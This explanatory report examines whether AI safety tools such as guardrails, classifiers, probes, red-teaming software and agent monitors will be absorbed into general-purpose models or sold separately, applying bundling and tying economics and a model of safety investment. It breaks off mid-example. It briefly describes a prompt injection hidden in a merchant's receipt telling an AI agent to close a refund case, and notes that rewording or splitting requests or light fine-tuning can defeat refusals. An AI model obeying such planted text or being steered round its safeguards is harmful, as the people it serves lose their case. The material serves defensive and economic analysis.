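# Whether AI safety tools are absorbed into general-purpose models or sold as separate products

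## What AI safety tools do and who can supply them

An AI safety tool is software or a service that prevents, detects or measures harmful or unintended behaviour of an AI system. Examples include a filter that stops a chatbot from giving out another customer's address and a program that attacks the chatbot before launch to find its weaknesses. Most companies that need these tools are deployers. They do not train AI themselves but build a product or process on someone else's general-purpose model, a large AI model that does many tasks on instruction. Model developers train such models and usually sell access to them, directly or through a cloud platform such as Amazon's or Microsoft's.

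A deployer can get its safety tools from the developer or cloud provider that supplies its model, or buy them from an independent vendor, a company that sells safety tools but does not develop or host the models its customers use them on. Developers and cloud providers keep adding safety features, and a capable general-purpose model can itself judge whether text is harmful. It is therefore unclear how much of this work will remain a separate product.

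Who supplies AI safety tools affects who pays for them. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, gives the example of competing travel agencies that put a chatbot on a rented model. If the chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, but in Tsoy's main economic model the company that trained the rented model bears no direct cost. Yet safety training by that company would help every agency, while an agency's own training helps only that agency.

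Who supplies a tool also affects who can inspect it and where it works. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, Amazon's cloud business changes the models behind its filters from time to time without any action by the customer, and it recommends that customers keep testing their own set-up. Microsoft applies its agent filters only to agents built in its own Foundry Agent Service, not to other agents the customer has registered in the same management console. Google's Model Armor, however, works with any model, according to Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails*, a directory of security products. Whether a cloud provider's tool locks the buyer in therefore depends on the tool.

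### The kinds of tool

Developers carry out safety training before deploying a model. They remove dangerous material from the training data, show the model examples of requests it should decline, and adjust it towards the answers that human raters prefer. The results are stored in the model's parameters, so they are present wherever the model runs. But the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes that a few dozen harmful examples in later training can sometimes undo safety training, and that a user can often get round a refusal by rewording the request or splitting it into steps.

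A guardrail is a filter that checks what goes into or comes out of a model and can block it. Who can supply one depends on how it is built. The easiest method is to ask a general-purpose model, such as a second copy of the protected model, whether a text is harmful. This takes little setup, but each message adds computing costs and delay. A specialised classifier is a model, usually small, trained only to sort content into harmful and harmless. It takes longer to develop but tends to run faster and cheaper. Meta's Llama Guard is one example. OpenAI released two others, the gpt-oss-safeguard models, for anyone to download, though Fortune (2025) reported that some security experts warned they could give companies a false sense of security.

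A linear probe is even cheaper. It is a very simple classifier that reads the model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes on the way to an answer. An outside company can read those numbers only if the model is open-weight (anyone can download and run it) or the developer grants access. Each new version of the model generally needs a retrained probe.

Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it misbehave, and evaluation software automates much of the work. For example, Promptfoo, which OpenAI (2026) agreed to buy in March, helps companies find data leaks, misuse of tools and openings for prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material a model reads are meant to make it act against its user or operator. A tester can do much of this from outside, just by sending the system messages.

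Monitoring tools track AI agents, which are AI systems that act through other software with little human oversight. Microsoft's Foundry Control Plane, for instance, traces the input, reasoning steps, tool calls, output and cost of an agent's run. It can also score live traffic for safety and quality, and raise an alert when a score crosses a threshold the customer has set.

Interpretability tools examine a model's internal computation to find out why it behaves as it does or whether it is hiding something. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, described such methods in February 2026 as uncommon in evaluation. Probes, a simple related method, are already used in filters.

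In a third-party audit, an outside body examines a developer's models or safety practices. Unlike the other tools, which change or measure what a system does, an audit produces a finding that other people can rely on, so the buyer is paying partly for the auditor's independence.

### One request to a bank's chatbot

Suppose a bank runs a customer-service agent on a rented model, and a customer asks for a refund of an £80 card payment she does not recognise. Several companies supply parts of that agent. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a typical arrangement in which one organisation provides the model, another hosts it, and the application's developer adds guardrails and its own company knowledge. Each can generally see and control only the part it manages.

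The bank can do some of the checking before the customer arrives by red-teaming the agent with its own staff, free software or a vendor's paid service. In each case, the bank pays whoever does the testing.

The customer's message then travels over the network to the bank's application, and a security company can inspect it on the way. Akamai and Cloudflare, which carry and protect web traffic for other businesses, both sell filters that do this. Agent Security Index lists Cloudflare's detection feature as a paid add-on for large customers. The bank could instead run an open-source filter in its own application, which would avoid a licence fee, but it would have to pay for the machines and engineers.

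The cloud platform checks the message next. On Amazon's platform, the guardrail compares the message in parallel with every policy the bank has switched on, which reduces delay. If the message violates a policy, the customer sees a reply the bank wrote in advance, and AWS charges the bank for the check but not for the model. Under Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)*, the bank can be charged for both the check and the model call even when the filter stops the prompt.

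The message about an £80 dispute is harmless, so it reaches the model, where the developer's own protections apply. Safety training may make the model decline some requests, and the developer may run classifiers alongside it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 falls back to a less capable model when its safeguards flag a query. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) announced a retuning that cut these fallbacks on biology questions by about 85% in the company's tests. A deployer does not choose such settings, which may help or inconvenience it, and pays for them as part of the model's price.

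To settle the dispute, the agent looks up the payment and fetches the merchant's receipt. The merchant may have hidden a line in the receipt that tells any AI reading it to close the case. The attack would then come through a tool, even though the customer's message and the model are harmless. Microsoft offers two checks, both still in preview. One scans what the agent is about to send to a tool, and the other scans what the tool returns. According to Microsoft, an agent's guardrail fully overrides the guardrail of the underlying model, so if the bank writes a custom one and leaves out the check on tool responses, nothing scans the receipt. The security company Check Point sells a filter that covers the same two points. The bank's own software must determine whether the agent may issue a refund without a human's approval, since only the bank knows what it is willing to lose.

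The draft answer then goes through an output check. Amazon's guardrail can replace the whole answer with a preset message or mask only the sensitive parts, such as an account number. The bank owes money for checking the customer's message, generating the answer and checking it, even if the customer never sees it. Afterwards the record of the exchange goes to a monitoring tool, which the cloud provider, a vendor or the bank may run. An auditor might ask for a sample of these records months later.

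Several of these checks overlap, and for some risks the developer should do them all. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), which examines the European Union's AI Act, argues that building safeguards into the model is a more reliable way to stop it from reproducing sensitive training data than adding a separate safeguard to every product built on it. But the developer has never seen the bank's refund policy, and the bank may not know about the weaknesses the developer found in testing. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) concludes that no single actor in the chain has a complete picture of how the system works.

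Faults can also arise from how components interact. Neumann and Singh imagine a workplace support chatbot to which an employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the case as a mental health crisis, and a model writes a crisis response, so a passing complaint ends up as a formal report to the employer. Testing each component alone could easily miss this, so someone has to test the whole system, and the supplier of one component is badly placed to do that.

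### Two meanings of absorption

People who say that general-purpose models will absorb safety tools may mean technical or commercial absorption, and either can happen without the other. In technical absorption, the model itself comes to do what a separate tool did. In commercial absorption, customers stop paying separately for a tool because it comes with the model or platform, whether or not it remains a separate component.

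| | Comes with the model or platform | Carries its own charge |
|---|---|---|
| **The general-purpose model does the job** | The model declines a harmful request because of its safety training | The bank pays for a second call to the same model, which judges the first answer |
| **A separate component does the job** | Anthropic's classifiers, which run alongside Claude | Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, which AWS bills according to the policies in use |

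An independent vendor can make a sale only in the bottom right cell, and even there it competes with Amazon. In the top right cell, the bank still spends money on safety, but the money goes to the model developer. In the bottom left, the vendor can lose the customer to a tool that is no better than its own. A general-purpose model's ability to do a safety job therefore doesn't determine who gets paid for it, and a vendor can lose a sale even when the model hasn't learned to do the job.

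Safety tools that come with a model still cost money. The first version of Anthropic's classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7%, and Anthropic acknowledged that this made its models more expensive to use. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes the next version, in which cheap classifiers screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to expensive ones. Combined with probes, this design cut the computing cost to one-fortieth of that of the researchers' baseline classifier. A developer can easily include a filter that cheap in the price of a model.

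A few arrangements don't fit neatly in the table. Microsoft's page on its classic portal says that content filters are on by default but that customers may be billed separately for them, so a default setting is poor evidence of commercial absorption. A probe takes the model's own computation as input, but it is trained separately, so it belongs in the bottom row. Developers keep some safeguards separable even in their own product lines. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the two as one model with different levels of safeguards. The version for general use has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

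### Where a tool can end up

For any one safety tool there are roughly five possible outcomes.

1. The general-purpose model does the job, and the separate tool disappears.
2. The developer or the cloud keeps the tool as a separate component and includes it in the price.
3. A security company folds it into a general suite. SentinelOne has built the guardrail product Prompt Security into its wider platform, and Check Point now sells what used to be Lakera Guard under its own name.
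4. The developer or the cloud sells it as a separate item, as AWS does with its guardrails.
5. An independent vendor sells it. Lasso Security announced a new filter in September 2026 that runs on ordinary processors and, by the company's own benchmarks, decides in under five milliseconds.

Agent Security Index counted 17 guardrail products in November 2026, of which five were open source or had an open-source edition. The open-source versions are free to download, but they do not come with a model, and the deployer has to run them.

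Some kinds of tool may be absorbed into general-purpose models while others are sold separately. Safety training is already part of the model. Whoever runs the model has an advantage in supplying probes, because outsiders normally cannot access the activations. Guardrails could come from a cloud provider, a security company or a start-up, since all of them can read the same text. A developer's audit of its own work would not be a third-party audit, however capable the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that preventing some harms may take defence-in-depth, meaning several independent layers of protection, so that one can fail without disaster. A deployer that gets every layer from one company may doubt how independent they are.

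A single tool can be built into a larger platform and also remain available separately. OpenAI plans to make Promptfoo's testing a native part of Frontier, its platform for building and running agents, though it gave no timetable. Promptfoo has said that it will stay open source and keep supporting a range of providers and models. TechInformed pointed out that Promptfoo's usefulness had never depended on OpenAI's models before the deal.

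## What the economics of bundling predicts

A company that sells both a model and a safety tool can price them separately or bundle them, which means selling both at one price. It can also tie them, which means refusing to sell the model to anyone who does not take the tool. Economists developed the theory of both practices before general-purpose models existed, with cable television, computer hardware and Windows in mind. The theory still gives fairly definite answers about when a seller should include a tool in the price and how much room that leaves for a rival.

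### Goods that cost little to copy

A seller rarely knows what each buyer would pay. Suppose buyers' values for a piece of software range evenly from 0 to 100, and an extra copy costs nothing. If the seller must set a single price, it earns the most by charging 50. Half the buyers pay that, and the other half go without, though nearly everyone in that second half would have paid something. The seller collects only half of what all the buyers together would have paid.

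A bundle reduces this loss because someone who has little use for one item will often have more use for another, so people differ less about a collection than about any one item in it. With two unrelated goods of this kind, the best price for the pair is about 82, two thirds of buyers take it, and revenue rises by about 9%. Bakos and Brynjolfsson's *Bundling Information Goods* (1999) uses the law of large numbers to show that the gain keeps growing as the seller adds goods. With 100 such goods, the seller collects at least 79% of what buyers would pay, without needing to know which buyer likes what. A cloud provider with dozens of features therefore has more to gain from adding a safety tool to its package than a start-up with two products does.

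These predictions depend on copies being nearly free. Bakos and Brynjolfsson calculated that if buyers' values for each good are spread evenly from 0 to 100, bundling two goods stops being more profitable than selling them separately once each costs about 14 to supply. For a very large bundle the limit is about 41, but it falls to 0.41 if only one buyer in a hundred has any use for each good. Some safety tools are useful to similarly few buyers. A filter that checks answers against one country's rules on drug advertising may be worth a lot to a few companies and nothing to everyone else, so even a small running cost is a reason to leave it out of the bundle.

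A good can be a poor fit for a bundle even if it costs nothing to run. Cable companies include hundreds of films in a subscription but charge separately for prize fights, probably because a few viewers will pay a great deal for a fight and most will pay nothing. Some buyers would also pay to avoid certain goods, such as advertisements. A safety filter that keeps blocking a biology laboratory's legitimate questions lowers what the laboratory will pay for a model that includes it.

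### An example with two buyers

Suppose a developer has two buyers. Buyer A values the model at 100 and the safety tool at 20. Buyer B values the model at 80 and the tool at 40. The tool costs nothing to run, and each buyer purchases a product if its price is no higher than the value they place on it.

If the developer prices the two products separately, it can sell the model to A alone at 100 or to both customers at 80. Selling to both brings in 160 rather than 100, so the developer charges 80. The tool brings in 40 whether the developer sells it to both customers at 20 or to B alone at 40, so total revenue is 200.

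But both customers value the pair at 120. If the developer sells only a bundle at that price, both buy it, earning the developer 240, the most the two customers would pay in total.

The developer could also offer a menu, with the model alone at 100 and the model plus tool at 120. Buyer B takes the pair, because the model alone costs more than it is worth to B. Both offers are priced at exactly what they are worth to buyer A, so cutting the model's price by a penny would make A choose the model alone. If A buys only the model, the developer earns 220, which is less than the bundle earns because A no longer pays 20 for the tool.

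Now suppose the tool costs 30 per customer to run. With separate prices, the developer would lose 10 on every sale if it charged 20 for the tool, so it charges 40, sells only to B and makes 10. With the 160 from the model, it makes 170 in total. The bundle still brings in 240, but running the tool for both customers costs 60, which leaves 180. The menu brings in 220, and running the tool only for B costs 30, which leaves 190.

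| What the developer offers | Profit if the tool costs nothing to run | Profit if it costs 30 per customer |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prices | 200 | 170 |
| One bundle at 120 | 240 | 180 |
| Model alone at 100, both at 120 | 220 | 190 |

The bundle earns less because the developer spends 30 to give A something A values at 20. The two strategies earn the same when the running cost is exactly 20, so the developer should include the tool for everyone below that cost and make it an optional tier above it. A linear probe belongs in the price of the model because it adds almost nothing to the computing bill, while a second large model that rereads every answer probably belongs in an optional tier. Anthropic's classifiers became better suited to bundling when their computing cost fell.

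When a developer offers the tool as an optional tier, the extra charge may be too low for an independent vendor to make money. In the menu, the developer charges only 20 more for the pair than for the model alone, although the tool costs 30 to run. The developer still gains because B would not have bought the model alone at 100, and selling B the pair earns a profit of 90. A vendor with the same running cost would lose 10 by selling the tool for 20.

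The example favors the bundle because the customer who values the model more values the tool less. Suppose instead that A values the tool at 40 and B values it at 20. The best bundle price is then 100, both customers pay it, and the developer earns 200, the same as it would from selling the products separately. This case may be more realistic, because a large bank could easily value both products more than a small shop does. When customers differ in this way, Bakos and Brynjolfsson recommend a different offer for each group. In their example, Network Associates sold identical bundles of anti-virus software to homes and businesses on separate price schedules.

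### What an included tool does to a rival's price

If the developer has chosen the bundle under the original values, buyer B already has a safety tool worth 40. An independent vendor then offers a better one, worth 50 to B. The vendor could charge up to 50 if B had no other tool, but B gains only 10 by switching and will pay at most 10.

The most the vendor can charge for the better tool has fallen by four fifths, to 10, even though the tool is no worse. If running, selling and supporting it costs more than 10, the vendor won't sell it. If those costs were 30, the tool would have to be worth at least 70.

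This limit depends on how much the second tool adds to the first, which may differ from the gap between their scores on the same test. If the two tools miss different attacks, B might run both. If the pair is worth 65 to B, the vendor could charge up to 25, even though its tool alone is worth only 50. A vendor can therefore charge more for catching attacks the included tool misses than for doing the same job slightly better.

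Bakos and Brynjolfsson drew the same conclusion about markets in general: a weaker good inside a bundle can earn more and reach more customers than a better good outside it. Their *Bundling and Competition on the Internet* (1999) extends this to market entry. A company with a large bundle can enter a new market by adding one more item, and can take most of the sales from a company that sells only that item. It can also deter single-product companies, even those with lower costs or higher quality, from entering its own markets.

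That prospect gives single-product companies less reason to create new markets, though it may give the bundle's owner more reason to. A start-up that invents a new kind of agent monitor runs the risk that a cloud provider will add a similar one to its bundle before the start-up has recovered its costs.

### Can a monopolist gain by tying?

A developer might go beyond offering a free tool and design its product so that customers can't buy the model without it. Economists associated with the University of Chicago long argued that even a monopolist gains nothing from this. In *Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion* (1989, published in the *American Economic Review* in 1990), Whinston quotes an illustration by Richard Posner. A customer will pay up to $1 for a calculation that needs one second of computer time and ten punch cards, which cost 1 cent each on the open market. The computer's owner can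 charge 90 cents for the second and let the customer buy cards elsewhere. Or it can require the customer to buy its own cards at 10 cents each, but they use up the whole dollar, so the computer time has to be free. The owner pays 10 cents for the cards and again keeps 90 cents.

On this argument, a developer with a monopoly should welcome independent vendors that sell good, cheap safety tools, because customers who spend less on the tools can spend more on the model.

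Whinston objected to the Chicago economists' assumption that the second product comes from a competitive market where a company's cost per unit doesn't depend on its sales. Many companies have fixed costs, such as research salaries, that they must pay however few customers they have. Such a company can go out of business if it loses enough sales, and the monopolist can then raise prices.

For example, suppose every buyer values the model at 100, and supplying it costs the developer 60 per buyer. Supplying a safety tool costs the developer another 15 per buyer, but a vendor can supply an identical tool at a cost of 5. When the products sell separately, the vendor charges just under 15, wins every sale and puts the margin of nearly 10 towards its fixed costs.

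Then the developer redesigns its product so that it can supply the model and the tool only as a pair. If a buyer chooses the vendor's tool instead of the pair, the developer also loses its profit of 40 on the model, so it will cut the pair's price sharply to keep that buyer. It breaks even on the pair at 75, which is 25 less than the model alone is worth to the buyer. The vendor cannot match that even by giving its tool away. A vendor that expects this leaves the market or never enters.

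The redesign has to be hard to reverse. As long as the vendor stays in business, tying also costs the developer money, because the bundle brings in less than the two products would separately. Whinston showed that, when all buyers value the monopolist's product equally, tying helps the monopolist only if it has committed to it, for example through the product's design. Training a safety function into a model is such a commitment, whereas a developer that gives away a separate filter can start charging for it next month.

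In this example, buyers can also use the safety tool without the developer's model. If the tool were useless without that model, Posner's conclusion would hold and the developer would have no reason to drive the vendor out. But Whinston found that tying can be profitable if buyers have an inferior substitute for the monopolist's product or another use for the tool. Both conditions are plausible here, because a guardrail that checks text can also protect another supplier's weaker model.

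Those other uses can also protect the vendor. If many of its customers place little value on the developer's model, they will keep buying the vendor's tool, and tying will not drive the vendor out of the market. An independent vendor is therefore most at risk when nearly all its customers depend on the same developer.

### Platform envelopment

*Platform Envelopment* (Eisenmann, Parker and Van Alstyne, 2011) applied this reasoning to platforms, which are products such as operating systems and marketplaces that connect users with one another or with other companies. A platform envelops a neighbouring market by adding that market's function to its own product and selling the two together. The new function doesn't have to be better than the one it replaces.

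Eisenmann and colleagues' main case is RealNetworks, which invented a technology for streaming audio and video and held more than 90% of the market in 1998. Microsoft added its own media player to Windows and the matching server software to Windows NT, at no extra charge. They say Microsoft's player had no major functional advantage, but most of RealNetworks' users already had Windows, and RealNetworks quickly lost market share.

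A bundle can take half of a rival's customers even without a discount. Suppose buyers' values for a platform and a neighbouring product each range evenly and independently from 0 to 100, and each product sells for 50. Half of all buyers take the neighbouring product. The platform's owner then adds an equally good version of that product and sells only the pair, at 100, the same as the two separate prices combined. The original supplier keeps only the buyers who value its product above 50 and the platform below 50, a quarter of all buyers.

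Network effects can make the loss worse. Real's software was more useful to broadcasters when more people had it, so each lost user made the remaining business less attractive. A deployer gains much less when other companies use the same guardrail. A vendor may learn from attacks on many customers, but a safety tool that loses some users is less likely than a media player to collapse.

Envelopment does not usually destroy its target. In a 2010 draft, Eisenmann and colleagues judged the outcomes of 42 attempts. In four, the target lost most or all of its position. In 30, the attacker entered successfully but the target held on. The other eight attempts failed or were going badly. These proportions are only suggestive, because the economists collected the cases to develop their theory, not as a representative sample, and some of the targets may have declined later.

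One of the 30 is close to safety tools. Microsoft added a malware-removal program to Windows, and Symantec, which sold security software, kept its position.

### What happened to the smaller companies

More recent studies measure the effects on complementors, the outside companies whose products work with a platform or are sold through it. These studies cover household goods and phone apps, so they apply to safety tools only by analogy, but they include far more companies than the older case studies.

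In *Competing with Complementors*, Zhu and Liu (2018) recorded 163,853 products that only outside sellers offered on Amazon in June 2013. Ten months later, Amazon had begun to sell 4,852 of them (3%) itself. Zhu and Liu then matched each of those products with a similar one that Amazon had not begun to sell.

In *Threat of platform‐owner entry and complementor responses*, Wen and Zhu (2019) studied what developers do before a platform owner releases a competing app. Google and Apple tend to follow each other, so when Apple released its own version of an app for the iPhone, developers of similar Android apps had reason to expect one from Google. Wen and Zhu compared threatened apps in three markets, including flashlights and podcasts, with other apps in the same categories.

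In *Sherlocking*, Leyden (2026) examined 23 occasions between 2016 and 2021 when Apple entered a market in its own App Store. Apple released a separate app on 14 of them and built the function into the phone's operating system on the other nine. Leyden followed the competing apps for nine months before and after each entry and compared them with similar Android apps.

Amazon was more likely to enter markets for products with high sales and good reviews, and less likely to enter those where sellers had to answer many questions from customers. For safety tools, the equivalent would be work that differs from one customer to the next, such as testing an agent against a particular bank's refund rules. If developers choose as Amazon did, they will build popular, standard filters into their models first.

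The effect on complementors' effort varied. Sellers who had faced Amazon's entry cut the number of products they offered on the site by about 24% relative to other sellers. On Android, developers reduced innovation on the threatened apps by 5.1%, but updated their unaffected apps 4% more and released 3% to 10% more new apps. Developers whose threatened apps were popular increased innovation on them by 7.8%. Leyden found no overall change in how often developers updated their apps. *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?*, which followed 6,620 apps around the launch of Google Photos in 2015, found a substantial increase in innovation by outside developers.

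The two app studies found that prices rose, which is surprising if a free rival limits what others can charge. Wen and Zhu measured an increase of 1.8%. In Leyden's data, the average price, counting free apps as zero, rose by $0.70 from a base of $0.81, mostly because some free apps began to charge. Apps that already charged raised their prices by about five cents, too little to distinguish from chance. On Amazon, outside sellers' prices hardly changed.

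These results are consistent with the limit in the worked example. About 80% of the apps in Leyden's study were free before Apple entered the market, so their prices were far below the most that a user would pay. Once Apple gives everyone a basic version, a developer may earn more by charging the smaller number of people who want more than that. The limit still applies to each of those customers, but it is higher for those who value the extra features more.

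Apple's entry had a larger effect when it built the function into the operating system than when it released a separate app. The average price rose by $1.17 in the first case and $0.15 in the second, and the share of free apps fell by 16.5 and 1.6 percentage points. Leyden suggests that this is because users cannot avoid or remove a built-in function, so competing developers have to change their business more. A safety function inside the model, or one that the platform switches on by default, is closer to the built-in case.

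Most complementors survived, at least at first. Sellers were 6 percentage points more likely to stop offering a product after Amazon entered, but more than 40% of sellers dropped their products even where Amazon had stayed out. Leyden found no significant effect on the number of apps leaving the App Store, and 68% of the study's estimates across all outcomes and markets showed no significant effect. But nine months is a short time, and a developer can leave an abandoned app on sale very cheaply. A safety vendor has to keep paying people to study new attacks, so it may not last as long on reduced sales. Amazon's entry also increased total sales of the affected products, but this may not help a seller if the platform makes the additional sales.

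User ratings fell sharply for the apps most similar to Apple's, while ratings for less similar apps improved. This agrees with the prediction that a free, included product does the most damage to companies selling nearly the same thing.

### Where the theory fits safety tools badly

Most of these economic models have one seller with a monopoly in its main product. But several developers sell capable general-purpose AI models, and a developer may include a safety tool only because its competitors do. Eisenmann and colleagues warn that competition between bundles can be exceptionally fierce. In that case, customers may get the tool for free without the developer earning any extra profit, and an independent vendor still can't charge much for its own tool.

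The buyer in the worked example also uses only one model. Suppose buyer B runs a second system on an open-weight model that comes with no filter. The vendor's tool adds 10 to the first system, where it replaces an included tool, and 50 to the second, so B will now pay up to 60. If the second model came with a filter worth 40 too, B would pay at most 20. Using a single tool for both systems would also spare B from maintaining two sets of rules. Model suppliers can offer this advantage too, since Google's Model Armor works with other companies' models.

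The arithmetic also assumes that B cares only about what a tool does, not who supplies it. That may be roughly true for a guardrail. But if B needs evidence about the developer's model that an outsider will accept, the developer's own tool may be worth nothing for that purpose, however well it works. If so, there is no 40 to subtract, and an independent supplier can charge up to the full 50.

Finally, B has to know that one tool is worth 50 and the other 40. Customers find it harder to judge a filter than a flashlight app, because the attacks a filter misses may go unnoticed. Suppose half the outside tools are worth 50 to B and half are worth 30, and B cannot tell which is which. On average they are worth 40, the same as the included tool, so B will pay nothing for any of them, not even the 10 it would have paid for a better tool it could identify.

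Doubts about quality can favour the platform in another way. Zhu and Liu cite earlier research showing that companies tend to bring work in-house when quality matters and their partners' output is hard to judge. A cloud provider that is unsure about outside filters may therefore build its own. Its customers then have the same difficulty judging the included filter. They may value it at 40 when it is worth 20, and turn down a tool that would have been worth 30 more to them.

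## What economic models say about who pays for safety

The two-buyer example took each buyer's value for the safety tool, 20 or 40, as given. Tsoy derives such a value from the accidents a deployer expects to pay for and the safety work the developer has already done. The result is a formula for how the developer and its customers divide the safety spending.

### One developer and several deployers

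Several competing deployers, such as the travel agencies, rent the same general-purpose model. The companies act in this order:

1. The developer decides how much safety training to do.
2. Each deployer bargains with the developer over its fee.
3. Each deployer decides how much safety training to add.
4. The deployers decide how much to sell, and prices adjust until customers buy it all.

Everyone looks ahead, so the developer takes the deployers' likely response into account when it decides.

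Safety training here means collecting examples and training the model on them. A deployer's own examples suit its business better than the developer's, so n examples from the developer are worth n^ρ of the deployer's own, where ρ (rho), a number between 0 and 1, measures how well general data carries over to the deployer's task. A deployer that adds k examples therefore has the equivalent of k + n^ρ examples of its own.

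Each unit the deployer sells then costs it

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here a is the cost that would remain with unlimited safety data, b is the extra accident cost, in fines and lost reputation, that more data can reduce, and β (beta) sets how fast that extra cost falls. The formula follows a pattern researchers have found in AI training generally, where errors keep falling as the data grows but each further example helps less.

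The values in this table are illustrative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | How well the developer's data carries over | 0.5 |
| β | How fast accident costs fall as data grows | 1 |
| A | How much a deployer's profit falls when its cost per unit rises by 1 | A × b = $10,000 |
| λ | What one more example costs a deployer | $1 |
| λ_p | What one more example costs the developer | $0.05 |
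| m | Number of deployers | 10 |
| γ | How alike the deployers' products are, from 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| φ | The developer's bargaining power, from 0 to 1 | 0.5 |

### How much each deployer adds

A deployer wants to keep the sum of its accident losses and its data spending as low as possible:

Ab / (k + n^ρ)^β + λk

One more example costs λ and reduces accident losses by βAb / (k + n^ρ)^(β+1). The deployer keeps adding examples until these two amounts are equal, which happens when its effective total reaches

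k_m = (βAb / λ)^(1/(1+β))

In the example, k_m is the square root of 10,000, or 100. The developer's data already supplies n^ρ of that total, and a deployer can't add a negative number of examples, so each deployer adds

k* = max(0, k_m − n^ρ)

| Developer's examples (n) | Worth to each deployer (n^ρ) | Each deployer adds (k*) | Effective total | Accident losses per deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
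| 400 | 20 | 80 | 100 | $100 |
| 2,500 | 50 | 50 | 100 | $100 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | $100 |
| 40,000 | 200 | 0 | 200 | $50 |

The developer's first 10,000 examples don't make any deployer's product safer, because each deployer cuts its own safety spending by exactly as much as the developer's data is worth to it. Accidents become rarer only after the deployers have stopped adding anything themselves.

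### Why the developer may stop too early

The developer gains from safety only because a deployer that saves money on safety will pay a higher fee. If the two have equal bargaining power, the developer collects half of the saving.

When the developer has 2,500 examples, one more is worth a hundredth as much to a deployer as an example of the deployer's own. It saves each of the ten deployers 1 cent, or 10 cents in total. The developer collects 5 cents, which is what the example costs, so it stops adding examples.

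The companies would do better as a group if the developer continued to 10,000. That would cost the developer another $375 and save the deployers $500, but fees would rise by only $250, leaving the developer $125 worse off. If the deployers jointly paid it, say, another $175 to continue, everyone would gain. Tsoy finds that separate bargaining over fees doesn't produce such a payment.

More deployers make the developer's work more profitable, because each example helps all of them. With twenty deployers and k_m still at 100, the developer would provide 10,000 examples, leaving the deployers nothing to add. In the full equations, k_m also falls when more deployers share a market of fixed size, because each sells less. In this example, the deployers therefore stop adding data once there are seventeen of them.

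The type of fee also affects how many examples the developer and deployers add. Under what Tsoy calls a subscription, a deployer pays the developer's computing costs plus a fixed sum. Under a per-token fee, it pays a markup on each piece of text the model processes. The markup raises the cost of every sale, so the deployer loses business to its rivals. In the example, each dollar of markup the developer collects costs the deployer about $1.23, so the developer can collect only about 41 cents of each dollar it saves a deployer, instead of 50. The developer stops at about 1,650 examples, and each deployer adds 59 examples instead of 50.

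Competition pushes deployers to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. A deployer with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals, but the industry gains nothing when customers move between deployers. In the example, combined profits would be highest if each deployer aimed for a total of 50 rather than 100. If consumers' gains from cheaper products are also counted, the best total is about 97.

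Adding competitors doesn't necessarily improve safety. Each extra rival reduces every deployer's sales, so each deployer has less profit to protect by preventing accidents.

### What is left for vendors

Tsoy's model includes no independent vendors, so any conclusion about them is an inference. The natural inference is that k* is the most they could sell, because a deployer can do that work itself or pay someone else to do it, but has no reason to buy more. If the developer provides 2,500 examples, the ten deployers together need the equivalent of 500 of their own. If it provides 10,000, they need none, so vendors can lose the whole market even if the developer never releases a competing tool.

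The market is larger where the developer's data transfers poorly to deployers. If ρ is 0.3 instead of 0.5, the developer stops at about 129 examples, which are worth about 4 to each deployer, and leaves each of them to add 96. This probably applies to a bank's refund rules. The number of customers who share a problem also matters. A developer with thousands of customers has good reason to train against toxic replies until no customer needs to add anything, but much less reason to train against a mistake that would affect only three of them.

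Higher accident costs also help vendors. If b quadruples, perhaps because regulators raise fines, k_m doubles to 200. The developer still stops at 2,500 examples, because while deployers are adding data, its work saves them only the cost of collecting more themselves. Each deployer now adds 150, three times as much as before.

Tsoy extends the model to several developers and argues that competition among them lowers fees without changing safety spending, provided deployers find it hard to switch. That seems right for a developer that keeps all its customers. But if the ten deployers split evenly between two developers, each developer has half as many customers to charge, so by the same formula it would supply only 625 examples. Each deployer would then add 75, while one using an open-weight model with only baseline safety would add 99.

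### When one company's work cannot replace another's

Crowding-out depends on the assumption that the two companies' efforts add up. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* compares this case, such as a city wall whose strength depends on the builders' combined work, with one in which a system is only as reliable as its weakest part, such as a wall that attackers can cross at its lowest point.

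When efforts add up, one party can do less if another does more. In the weakest-link case, where the lower effort determines the level of safety, a party gains nothing by doing more than the other, so each matches the other's effort up to the most it is willing to do. Suppose a deployer is willing to go as high as 100 and the developer raises its effort from 50 to 80. The deployer cuts its effort from 50 to 20 if efforts add up, but raises it from 50 to 80 in the weakest-link case.

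Some safety tools probably substitute for the developer's safety work, while others complement it. Training against toxic replies largely adds up, whether the developer or the deployer does it. But the developer's training can't make up for a bank letting its agent issue refunds without approval. A more reliable model may even make it worthwhile for the bank to spend more on permission checks, in which case better general-purpose models would increase sales of those checks.

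### How a weak safety rule can backfire

A government could require every deployer's product to reach a minimum level of safety. Tsoy finds that such a rule never reduces safety. In the example, a minimum of 90 changes nothing because the deployers already reach 100. A minimum of 150 leaves the developer at 2,500 examples and makes each deployer add 100 instead of 50.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, reached a different conclusion about weak rules. In the simplest version of their model, one developer and one deployer agree how to share revenue before either invests. Revenue equals the product's final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

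Suppose the developer and the deployer share revenue equally. With no rule, the developer brings safety to 0.25 and the deployer raises it to 0.50. Each earns 0.1875. The deployer would add 0.25 whatever the developer did, so if the developer did nothing, safety would fall to 0.25 and the developer would earn only 0.125.

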